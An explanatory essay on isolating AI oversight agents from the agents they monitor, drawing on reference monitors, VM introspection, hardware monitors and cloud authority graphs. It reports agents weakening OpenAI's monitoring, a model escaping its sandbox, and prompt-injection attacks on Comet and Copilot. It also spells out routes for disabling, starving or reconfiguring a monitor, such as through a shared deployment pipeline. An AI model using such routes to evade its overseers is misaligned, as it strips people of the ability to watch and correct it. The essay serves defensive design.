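# Isolating an oversight agent from the systems it monitors

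## What is an oversight agent, and what would it mean to isolate it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Companies use such agents to change code, query databases and operate cloud services, sometimes for hours unwatched. An oversight agent is another AI system, usually with conventional software around it, that watches these agents and reports on them or intervenes. The monitored system consists of the watched agents and the tools, code and accounts they can use.

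Such arrangements are already common. *Tether* (2026), which proposes a formally verified monitor for agents that work in a computer terminal, notes that many products have a second language model review an agent's commands before they run. Other oversight agents read the records afterwards and alert a person when something looks wrong.

Isolating an oversight agent means setting it up so that the agents it monitors cannot switch it off, use its credentials or change the records it reads. An overseer is of little use if they can do these things, and they can do them without intending any harm. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

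Isolation differs from sandboxing, the more familiar measure. A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the working agent can reach, while isolation limits what can reach the overseer. A perfect sandbox would make isolation unnecessary, but an agent needs access to things to do useful work, and one of those things may be the repository that holds the overseer's code. Sandboxes also fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and found one. If the overseer's safety depends on the sandbox, the company loses both when the sandbox fails, which is when it most needs oversight.

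An agent can do a lot of harm with access that its task requires, which is a problem for people who would rather put all the effort into sandboxes. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that constraints alone assume one can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. That is a little unfair to sandboxes, since one that denies everything by default needs a list of what the task requires, not a list of failures.

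### A monitor in use

OpenAI uses an oversight agent to monitor its own models, including its coding agent, Codex, when staff use it internally. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had mainly monitored internal deployments and the largest reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and reward), and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It expanded the monitoring after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

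OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the current design as four automated layers backed by people. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to a reviewer model. The reviewer checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the text a model can take in at once). If the reviewer flags something, the system calls in an investigative agent, which can go back through the available transcripts and run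 its own code in an isolated environment.

In the most serious cases, which are likely breaches of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour between the first flag and the pause even if both targets are met. The response was faster in the one real case with published timings. In September, a model in training reached the open internet through a misconfiguration, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Monitoring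 uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

OpenAI monitors its long-running models with a system that can pause a session by itself. The system reviews the whole sequence of the agent's steps, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. It alerts the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. The user knows best what the agent should be doing, but also has the most reason to want the job finished.

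### What a guarantee has to name

In a smaller example, a company has a worker agent that changes code in a repository and calls cloud tools that let it start servers, deploy new versions of a program and read files in storage. An oversight agent reads the record of each tool call. When something looks wrong, it alerts an engineer, and it can have the worker paused. The records reach the oversight agent by the observation path, and the pause reaches the worker by the command path.

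To call this overseer "isolated" means very little until one names who might interfere with it, what they cannot change, by which means they cannot change it, and what has to be true for the claim to hold. A claim with those four parts is an isolation guarantee. Here is a weak one:

> The worker agent cannot change the oversight agent's prompt with its file-editing tool, assuming that the tool checks file paths correctly.

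And a strong one:

> The worker agent cannot change the oversight agent's program, prompt, model, keys or stored records, or block its pause command, by any action on any machine or cloud service. Nor can any code the worker writes or runs, or any account it can come to use. This assumes that the hardware, the software that keeps virtual machines apart and the cloud provider's permission system all work correctly, and that no administrator with power over both agents helps the worker.

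The weak guarantee can hold even if the worker edits the prompt. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). They found that access checks were built into individual tools, so a write refused by one tool could succeed through another. In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files.

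Even the strong guarantee cannot cover the overseer's verdict, because the verdict should depend on what the worker does. If the worker could not affect the overseer's output at all, the verdict would be the same whatever the worker did. A guarantee therefore covers named parts of the oversight agent, never all of its behaviour. Most of the difficulty in isolating an agent that has to read the worker's output comes from this limit.

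### Who might interfere

Trouble can come from four places, and a guarantee good enough for one of them may be useless against another.

The worker may make a mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen recount that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An agent cleaning up a server could likewise delete the overseer's log by accident. Modest barriers are quite effective against such mistakes because the agent isn't trying to get around them.

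Hostile text may also mislead the worker. Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or an email can work as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a web page that directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract credentials, and a flaw that let an attacker use an email to instruct Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out sensitive files. A worker that follows such a command uses its own legitimate access for an outsider's aims. The same text can also reach the overseer, because it reads what the worker read.

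The worker may also act against its operators with no outsider involved, because it pursues a goal past the limits they set. The model that spent an hour trying to get around its sandbox is an example. This case differs in practice because the worker persists, and a barrier that stops one careless attempt may not stop an hour of deliberate ones.

The remaining source is the human administrator, who is also the easiest to forget. Someone who maintains both systems can change either one, even if the two agents are isolated from each other. That person may be malicious or hurried, or the worker may run on their laptop.

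It isn't always clear whether an agent weakened oversight by mistake or because it was inclined to avoid it. After two agents weakened its monitoring in October, OpenAI said that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI is testing for an inclination to avoid oversight. A guarantee about what an agent *can* do doesn't require anyone to settle that question first.

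### Five separations

Five kinds of separation could support the strong guarantee. They overlap, and a gap in one often undoes another.

- Process separation means that the oversight agent runs where the worker cannot stop it, alter its program or memory, or use up the computing resources it needs. The two may run as separate processes on one machine, in separate virtual machines, or on separate hardware.
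- Credential separation means that the two hold different keys and accounts, with no authority path from the worker to the overseer, that is, no chain of permissions by which the worker's identity can come to exercise the overseer's powers. A worker that cannot read the overseer's key but can edit the rule that decides who gets the key has such a path.
- Data separation means that the overseer's evidence comes from a place the worker cannot write to, such as a gateway that records each tool call as it passes. Without it the overseer reads the worker's own account of its work.
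- Communication separation means that only the messages named in the design can pass between the two, in a form that limits what they can carry. It extends to covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication, such as timing or free disk space.
- One-way flow means that records travel from the worker to the overseer and nothing travels back along the same route. The pause command then needs a route of its own, and the guarantee has to account for that route as well.

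### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem fifty years ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study it commissioned, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), defined the threat as a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. A misbehaving worker agent poses much the same threat.

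Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to access an object (a file, device or other program) against a table. The table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute. The monitor allows the access if the cell permits it and refuses it otherwise. In the example, the worker's row would have "write" under the code repository and nothing under the overseer's prompt.

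The hardware and software that do the looking-up have to satisfy three requirements. They must be tamper-proof, because a check that a user can alter protects nothing. They must always be invoked, with no access that goes round them. And they must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that the check works in every case. Attacking the system to see whether it holds is no substitute: Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers fails to get in, one has learned only that the security of the system is unknown. (No such team had failed at the time.)

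His example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But a program had to call GCOS to read or write a file, and most of GCOS ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

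Under Anderson's rule, any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. They are now called part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. It is nearly always larger than it looks. For the worker and its overseer, it includes the operating system, the cloud provider's permission system, whatever software writes the tool-call records, and the pipeline that builds and installs new versions of the overseer. If the worker can commit code to that pipeline, it is part of its own monitor's trusted computing base. Anderson raised the same problem about people, warning that maintainers could leave "trap doors" in an operating system, and concluded that everyone who designs or maintains the base has to be trustworthy. He also listed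 his concept's assumptions: the system knows who each user is, nobody physically tampers with the machines, the communication lines are protected, and the hardware works. Each of these belongs in the "assuming" clause of an isolation guarantee.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a permission checker for agents and lists the parts that must be taken on trust. The checker's core runs in Lean, a language in which one can prove properties of a program mathematically. The proof does not cover the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data came from, the judgements of scanning tools, or the behaviour of the external tools themselves. Human reviewers must also be trusted, because the core checks that an approval exists and that nobody uses it twice, but cannot check that the reviewer was right to give it.

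### How far a language model can meet the three requirements

Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to defences for today's agents. Rules written into an agent's own prompt failed all three. Monitors outside the agent did much better, and the results for language models used as monitors varied by requirement.

Conventional software can ensure that a language model checks every tool call by invoking the model and holding the call until a verdict arrives, but only for calls that pass through that software. A monitor that reads at the end of a turn, as OpenAI's reviewer does, cannot provide this check because the commands have already run. Holding every action also creates problems. *Kairos* (2026), which puts a monitor on the host machine where all of an agent's traffic passes, argues that a monitor forced to decide immediately will err towards blocking legitimate work or letting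 attacks out, because whether an action is authorised often depends on an intention that nobody specified beforehand. It proposes holding an action's effects in a staging area and deciding when they are about to become final.

A company can put the overseer's program, prompt and weights (the numbers that make up the model) where the worker cannot change them. In that sense, a language model can be as tamper-proof as any other program. But the worker writes much of the text that the overseer reads, and that text can change the overseer's verdict even if its program stays the same. In two of the deployed agents that Li and colleagues examined, the built-in monitor received the text of the action it was judging. One of the two also received the agent's own justification and stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. When the researchers fed the monitors malformed, empty or missing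 replies from the underlying model, the monitors blocked the action in all ten combinations. They were therefore fail-closed, meaning that the agent stops when its overseer is unavailable. The researchers also argue that a monitor could be talked into approving something harmful, but they did not test this on either one.

A language model cannot meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Nobody can analyse a large neural network thoroughly enough to show that it will judge every case correctly, and Li and colleagues give at most a partial mark to any monitor whose correctness depends on one. The best available arrangement is probably a small conventional gate that refuses to release a tool call without a verdict from the overseer. The gate can satisfy all three of Anderson's requirements. One could then prove that a verdict was required and that it came from the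 real overseer, but not that it was sensible.

### Influence and error

Even if the strong guarantee holds and the worker has no influence on any named part of the overseer, both can make the same mistake. If they run on the same model, and that model has learned to treat a dangerous deployment setting as harmless, the worker will choose the setting and the overseer will approve it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two components fail together because they share a weakness, even though neither can influence the other.

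Suppose the worker makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100, and the overseer misses one dangerous mistake in 20. If the overseer's misses are unrelated to which mistakes the worker tends to make, a dangerous mistake gets past both in one task out of 2,000. If the overseer misses exactly the mistakes that the worker makes, the rate is one in 100, the same as with no overseer, even though the two are just as isolated from each other as in the first case.

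An overseer can also have different blind spots from the worker without being isolated from it. If the overseer comes from a different developer but its settings file sits in the worker's repository, the worker could change those settings, and the different blind spots would not help. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the worker can't influence the overseer and that the two make independent errors. Independent errors matter more as developers hand oversight to their own models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

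## Can the monitored system stop, alter or starve its monitor?

The most direct way for a worker agent to interfere with its overseer is to end the overseer's program. The worker could also change the program while it runs, or use so much memory or processor time that the overseer falls behind. If a badly written test fills the disk where the overseer keeps its records, the overseer stops recording.

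### Seven places to run an overseer

The worker's ability to stop, alter or starve the overseer depends mostly on where the overseer runs. The arrangements below are ordered roughly from least to most separate. The last column assumes that the worker has ordinary permissions and no administrator password.

| Where the overseer runs | What the two still share | What the worker could do |
|---|---|---|
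| In the worker's own process | Memory, files, user account, kernel, processor, power | Rewrite the overseer in memory, or take it down by crashing |
| Separate process, same user account | Files, user account, kernel, processor, power | Stop the overseer or edit its program and settings |
| Separate user account | Kernel, processor, supply of memory and disk space, power | Use up memory, disk or processor time; take over through a flaw in the kernel |
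| Container beside the worker | Kernel, processor, power, often a network address | The same, unless someone has set limits; flood the overseer with requests |
| Separate virtual machine | The software that runs virtual machines, physical processor, power | Compete for processor time; break out through a flaw in that software |
| Separate host | Network, often a cloud account | Flood the network; reach the overseer through the cloud's permissions |
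| Dedicated hardware | Whatever the device plugs into | Cut its power or block its view, if it sits inside the worker's machine |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process (a running program) its own memory and stops other processes from reaching into it. Two pieces of code in the same process have no such barrier between them. The worker's model usually runs on a provider's servers, and the text it sends back can't change anything until a program acts on it. But if the agent's software runs Python code written by the model in the overseer's process, that code can rewrite the overseer.

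Even if the overseer has its own process, running it under the same user account as the monitored system means the kernel lets either process stop the other, edit the other's files and, on many systems, attach a debugger and change the other's memory. Giving the overseer a separate account prevents all three and adds almost no overhead.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel allows to see only their own files and each other. Administrators can cap its memory and processor time, but containers on the same machine normally share a kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Microsoft has moved at least one of its agents, the Azure SRE Agent, to small virtual machines.

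The last two rows are not strictly in order. A card inside the worker's machine has its own processor and memory but, unlike a server in another building, loses power when the machine does.

The parts of a real overseer are often separated from the worker to different degrees. The overseer's model may run on a provider's servers, while the script that calls the model, the file that holds its prompt and the queue of records waiting for it sit on the worker's machine. The worker can't reach the model, but it can stop the script, and then the model receives no records. The isolation guarantee is only as strong as the least separate part the overseer needs, which here is anything on the worker's machine.

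### Watching from outside a virtual machine

Security engineers faced the same choice with intrusion detection, which means looking for signs that an attacker has got into a computer. A detector on the watched computer could inspect it closely, but an attacker who took over the computer could also disable the detector. A detector on the network would keep working after such an attack, but it could inspect only traffic. In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed running the watched computer as a virtual machine and putting the detector outside it.

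Their design depends on the virtual machine monitor, a thin layer of software that lets one physical machine run several virtual ones. It prevents software inside a virtual machine from changing anything outside it. It can read all of the virtual machine's memory, registers and devices, and it can intercept certain operations, such as writes to a protected part of memory.

All this assumes that the virtual machine monitor is hard for attackers to break. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that it was simple enough to implement correctly, because it needs no file system or network software, and researchers had built two in about 30,000 lines of code each. That is small for an operating system but still a lot to verify completely, and other engineers have since built smaller separation kernels and proved properties of them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum thought that mistakes were most likely in the drivers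 for virtual devices. They also called a compromise of the virtual machine monitor catastrophic for their design, since everything else relied on it.

Interpreting the raw memory is the hard part. Suppose the detector must check whether anyone has altered sshd, the program that handles remote logins. The virtual machine monitor can supply any page of memory, but a page is just a block of numbers. To find sshd, the detector needs to determine where the operating system put the program and which parts are in memory rather than still on disk. Only the watched system's own tables contain this information.

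Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted a tool for examining crashed Linux systems. The tool used the kernel's debugging information to locate and interpret each table, so the detector could determine, for example, which programs were running. This works only while the monitored system keeps to the expected layout. If an attacker makes the system use a new table and leaves the old one in place, the detector keeps reading the old one. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, blocked changes to some of the most important structures, but they acknowledged that many others remained unprotected.

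Tests of Livewire used publicly available attacks, including a worm, a tool for capturing network traffic, and several rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). One check caught rootkits that hid programs by comparing the watched system's own list of running programs with what was in memory. Another locked sensitive parts of the kernel and prevented all of the kernel backdoors from installing. A third searched memory for known fragments of malicious code and found every attack for which it had a fragment, sometimes before the attack had run. It gave several false alarms at first because fragments such as the word "adore" were too common. The checks that waited for a forbidden event caused no measurable slowdown when nothing triggered them.

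These results are good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence that it works against an attacker who knows the monitor is there. All the attacks predated Livewire, and the researchers expected attackers to develop countermeasures if the approach spread.

Livewire also had to be protected from the data it read. An attacker who controlled the watched system could, for example, make a list in memory loop back on itself so that the code reading it never finished. The researchers therefore put the code that interpreted memory in its own process with few permissions, where the rest of the detector could stop and restart it. An AI overseer needs similar protection around the programs that unpack the worker's logs and files.

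### A monitor on its own card

In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) gave the monitor its own hardware, a small computer on a card plugged into the machine it monitored. The card read the machine's memory directly, without going through its processor or relying on its kernel, so it could keep working after an attacker had taken full control of the kernel.

The card first computed hashes of important parts of the kernel, at a time when the researchers believed it was clean. A hash is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data, and it almost certainly changes if the data does. Every 30 seconds the card recomputed the hashes and reported any difference over its own cable to a separate laptop, where a person decided whether the change was legitimate. The card detected all 12 rootkits in the test within 30 seconds of installation.

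The card and the machine's processor competed for access to memory, so more frequent checks slowed the machine down. A web server on the machine handled 0.84% less traffic with a check every 30 seconds, 1.59% less at 15 seconds, 3.8% less at 5 seconds and 13.5% less when the card checked continuously. An attacker who altered the kernel and restored it between checks could escape notice, so Petroni and colleagues suggested making the intervals random.

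This monitor still shared power and a data connection with the machine, so an attacker could disable the monitor by switching off the machine or repeatedly resetting its cards. To guard against this, the laptop regularly checked that the card still responded.

The card also depended on the kernel to interpret memory. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the kernel maps to physical locations. For part of the kernel, the card could find the physical location by subtracting a fixed number:

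> physical address = virtual address − 0xC0000000

For the rest, it had to follow the kernel's own mapping tables. Those tables belonged to the system that the card existed to distrust.

Unlike Livewire, the card could not pause the processor or read its registers. It could detect changes but could not prevent malicious code from running. It also had trouble with data that changed constantly, such as the list of running programs, because it might read the list halfway through an update.

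Later designs addressed some of these problems. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues) describes a hardware monitor that responds to events and handles parts of the kernel that change in normal use. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) uses a coprocessor that Intel already includes in its machines. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) modified the monitored code to send information about its own behaviour to an isolated coprocessor. This makes the behaviour much easier to interpret, but the monitor relies on messages from the code it is monitoring.

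Interpretation is harder for an AI overseer. A worker agent can do serious damage while the kernel stays intact, for example by deleting a customer database with a valid command. The overseer would find it very hard to tell from a page of memory that the command was wrong, and much easier to tell from the tool call and the task that led to it. Designers therefore have a reason to put the overseer close to the worker, where the tool calls are.

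### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft (2026) took this approach with the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that it released in April. The toolkit intercepts each action an agent attempts and checks it against written rules before it runs. This is closer to a conventional gate than to an oversight agent, although *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, also describes a classifier that looks for dangerous goals however the agent words them.

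In its basic form, the toolkit belongs in the first row of the table, although much of its vocabulary, such as "kernel" and "rings" of privilege, comes from operating systems. According to Microsoft's *Architecture*, the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's Python code. Microsoft (2026) advertised the toolkit to users of its Agent Framework as adding governance and audit "in the same process". The notes for an earlier version, PyPI's *Agent OS*, told users to run agents in containers for true isolation.

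For high-security uses, Microsoft's architecture page recommends running each agent in a separate container "with the governance middleware inside". The container protects other systems from the agent, but it does not separate the agent from the middleware that checks it, because both run in the same container.

Running the check in the same process as the agent has advantages. The check can see an action's arguments and context before the action runs. Developers can add it to an existing agent with a few lines of configuration, so they may install it when they would skip a better check that took more work. It's also very fast. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, evaluating the rules takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, while a network round trip in a distributed deployment adds 1 to 10 milliseconds.

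Speed seems a weak reason for most agents to share a process with their overseer. A language model often takes seconds to write its next command, so few users would notice another 10 milliseconds. The delay would matter for a program that makes thousands of small calls without waiting for a model. Context is a better reason, but the overseer doesn't have to share a process to get it. The agent's software could send the same information to another process, as long as a gate there holds the action until the answer comes back.

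The case against sharing a process depends on what the agent can run. If the agent can only choose from a fixed set of tools, none of which executes code or writes to the toolkit's files, sharing a process may be acceptable. But a coding agent could run code inside the interpreter that changes the checker directly. A command it starts as a separate program couldn't do so as easily, but might still edit the rules on disk or stop the process. Once the toolkit has approved a script, it doesn't monitor what the script does through the operating system. A check in the operating system's kernel would detect those actions, but as file and network operations that reveal little about the task behind them.

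The toolkit can also let an agent alter its monitor by design. It gives agents trust scores, and by default, according to mosiddi, an agent with a score of 900 or more out of 1,000 has full system access and can modify the rules. Companies can change the thresholds, but a company that wanted the strong guarantee would have to remove that power from the monitored agent altogether, however well it had behaved.

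Microsoft offers a more separate arrangement for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes running the toolkit as a "sidecar", a neighbouring container that the agent's software contacts over a local connection. The toolkit keeps running if the agent's process crashes, and the agent can't write to the toolkit's memory, but the two still share a kernel. OpenClaw doesn't contact the sidecar by default, so the sidecar checks only the actions that somebody writes code to send it. An automatic proxy that would catch tool calls without changes to the agent was still listed as unbuilt in the guide.

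### When the monitor goes silent

An overseer that has stopped working looks the same from outside as one with nothing to report. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a message the overseer sends regularly to show it is still running. If the messages stop, a separate program called a watchdog raises the alarm. The watchdog has to run where the monitored system can't stop it, and that system must not be able to forge the messages.

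Suppose the oversight agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the watchdog raises the alarm at the third consecutive miss. The alarm then comes about 30 seconds after the oversight agent fails if it had just sent a heartbeat, or about 20 seconds after if the next one was almost due. The worker can therefore act unwatched for up to about 30 seconds, plus however long the response takes. A worker that runs one command every two seconds could run about 15 commands before the alarm.

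Raising the alarm at the first miss would cut this to 10 seconds, but it would cause far more false alarms. If the network randomly loses one heartbeat in 100, an alarm at the first miss would go off falsely about every 17 minutes, while three random losses in a row would happen about once every four months.

In the OpenClaw guide's example, a health check runs every 15 seconds with three retries. A sidecar crash can therefore go undetected for about 45 seconds, and a hang for longer, because each check can take up to 5 seconds to time out. In that example, Docker, which runs the containers, waits until the sidecar is healthy before starting the agent, but does not stop the agent if the sidecar fails later. Microsoft says the health checks are already configured for deployments on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines, but the configuration file in the guide contains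 none.

A heartbeat can also continue after the useful part of a monitor has failed. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled at 2:14 p.m. The operators didn't know, and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. According to the US–Canadian task force that investigated, the software's server kept running until 2:41. A backup server then took over, inherited the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. An automatic page alerted technical staff, who restarted the main server but didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked.

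Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The operators' own system showed no alarms, so they were slow to believe callers from other organisations who reported trouble. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

A heartbeat from FirstEnergy's server would have continued for 27 minutes after the last alarm. A heartbeat from the alarm software would have been better, if the software could send one only after successfully processing an alarm. The equivalent for an oversight agent is to send a harmless test record through the whole observation path and check that the agent returns the right verdict. A message from the program that calls the model would show only that the program is running.

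The Agent Governance Toolkit could also fail silently. Microsoft warns that if a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* recommends a strict mode, which refuses any action that no rule permits, and commands that check whether enforcement is working.

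### Stop or carry on?

When a watchdog detects that the overseer is missing, a fail-closed design stops the worker and a fail-open design lets it continue. A company can build both behaviors into one product without intending to. The Agent Governance Toolkit blocks an action if an error occurs while it evaluates the rules, but by default permits every action if it has no rules to evaluate.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum found that the choice of how to respond when a monitor crashes depends heavily on where the monitor sits. A detector that runs as an ordinary program can't freeze the whole computer when it crashes, because the computer's operating system has to restart the detector. A network detector could block traffic, but one fault might then cut off many computers. A virtual machine is easy to stop from outside. Livewire could suspend the machine at a suspicious event and keep it suspended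 until the detector signaled it to continue, even if the detector had crashed.

A similar mechanism can control an agent's tool calls. The gate that releases them can require a permission that expires after 30 seconds and that only the overseer can renew. If the overseer fails, the worker stops within 30 seconds, even if nobody notices the failure or sends a pause command.

When a system fails closed, workers stop whenever their overseer is unavailable. For an overseer with 99.9% availability, that is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Anyone who can crash the overseer can also halt the company's agents. A company that suffers this often will be tempted to add a bypass, which makes the system fail open. Some tasks are also dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a database from one server to another. It seems reasonable to fail closed for actions that are hard to undo and allow a short grace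 period for reading files or running tests, as long as somebody makes that choice in advance.

The worker can also leave the overseer running but starve it of processor time or memory. One defence is to reserve some of each for the overseer. The OpenClaw guide reserves a quarter of a processor core and 256 megabytes of memory for the sidecar, and caps it at half a core and 512 megabytes. It sets no limit on OpenClaw's own container, which is more likely to use too much. The cap could even make things worse during a burst of activity, when the sidecar has the most to check.

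Reserving resources for the overseer doesn't help if the worker produces more than the overseer can read. When the queue of events grew too long, Livewire suspended the watched machine until the detector caught up. An AI overseer needs the same rule, since reading is slow and expensive for a language model. It also needs its own allowance of model calls. If the worker and the overseer share one company-wide limit, a worker that starts 50 helper agents could use it up, and the provider would then reject the overseer's requests, even if the two ran on separate machines.

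### Monitors that damage what they watch

A monitor powerful enough to resist interference may also be powerful enough to cause a disaster. Security companies have long put parts of their products in the Windows kernel, where they can see almost everything and ordinary programs can't tamper with them. On 19 July 2024, one of these companies, CrowdStrike, sent out a faulty configuration file for its Falcon software. The file made Falcon's kernel component read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed Windows. The same error in an ordinary program would probably have crashed only that program.

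CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had pointed out 21 years earlier that a detector inside the kernel shares its faults with the kernel, so a serious error in either will often crash the whole system.

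Microsoft responded with a programme to make Windows more resilient. In June 2025 it announced a preview of a platform that would let security companies run their products outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. A fault in one of them should be much less likely to crash the machine. But a monitor outside the kernel still depends on the kernel for its information and protection, so an attacker who controls the kernel can hide activity from it. Livewire avoids this problem by running outside the whole virtual machine, but it has to reconstruct everything from the virtual machine's memory.

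An AI overseer could do similar harm through a bad update, or by mistakenly pausing hundreds of agents at once. A company can limit the risk from bad updates by updating a few overseers before the rest, which CrowdStrike had not done with its file. It can limit the risk from mistaken pauses by restricting what an overseer may do. Livewire's detector could suspend or restart only the virtual machine it watched, so Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected that an attacker who took over the detector could at worst disrupt that machine. An overseer that only reads records and requests pauses doesn't need an administrator's account.

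## Whose keys does the monitor use, and who can change them?

A monitor on its own hardware still needs keys to read the records of the system it watches and to pause that system. Other people and programs still have permission to change the monitor's settings, and in a cloud they can do so from any machine. The monitor's safety therefore depends on who holds which permissions as well as on where it runs.

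People and programs act in a cloud under identities, which are accounts with permissions, and prove who they are with credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. Credential isolation means that none of the monitored system's identities can, directly or indirectly, gain the power to change, disable or impersonate the oversight agent. A worker that could send messages as the oversight agent could approve its own actions.

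Separate passwords stop the worker from logging in directly as the overseer, but the worker doesn't need the overseer's password if it can reset that password or edit the list of who may change the overseer's settings. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule about who has access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on.

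### The authority graph

A graph makes this search easier. It has a point for each identity and an arrow from one identity to another if the first can use the second's key, change its program, settings or permissions, or get it to act without a proper check. An authority path is a chain of such arrows. Suppose the company with the worker agent has six identities:

| Identity | What it can do | Arrows to |
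|---|---|---|
| Worker agent | Propose code, start servers, read files in storage | Pipeline |
| Deployment pipeline | Install any code that passes the tests; write the settings of every service | Worker, gateway, overseer |
| Gateway | Forward the worker's tool calls and record them | Worker |
| Oversight agent | Read the records, alert the engineer, pause the worker | None |
| Engineer | Set the worker's tasks, edit the pipeline's tests | Worker, pipeline |
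| Administrator | Change anyone's permissions | All five others |

The worker has no arrow to the overseer, so a review of the worker's own permissions would find nothing wrong. But the worker can still reach the overseer through the pipeline:

1. The engineer asks the worker to fix a bug. In the same change, the worker edits the overseer's settings file, which is in the same repository.
2. The change passes the tests, which cover the company's product but not the overseer.
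3. The pipeline installs the change under its own identity, which has permission to write the overseer's settings.
4. The overseer restarts with settings that the worker wrote.

Neither the worker nor the pipeline exceeded its permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem semantic privilege escalation. An agent makes a sequence of calls that are each authorised, but their combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. A system that checks one call at a time can't detect this.

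Pipelines are likely to contain hidden paths because they need broad permissions. An attacker who takes over a pipeline's identity can change configurations and, in badly designed systems, the access policy, according to NHIMG's *Why are CI/CD identities so dangerous when compromised?* A similar path can exist on a single machine. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns that an agent with no tool for running commands may still be able to write a file that another program later runs.

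To remove the path, the company can give the overseer its own repository and pipeline, and take away the old pipeline's permission to write the overseer's settings. The company also has to stop the old pipeline from changing permissions, or the worker could use it to restore the one that was removed. A cloud server can run under an identity chosen by whoever starts it, so a worker that can choose any identity could start a server under the new pipeline's. The company can prevent this by restricting the worker to a short list of permitted identities.

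The company could instead keep the shared pipeline and require the engineer to approve any change to the overseer's files. This takes less work, but changes can still reach those files through the pipeline, and a hurried engineer might approve a long change without reading all of it.

Large companies have too many identities to draw the graph by hand. Security companies sell software that draws it, and SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* extends this approach to the identities of AI agents. Other tools can analyse access policies automatically.

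### Fewer permissions, and more than one person

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. In the graph, there are fewer arrows and so fewer chains to follow.

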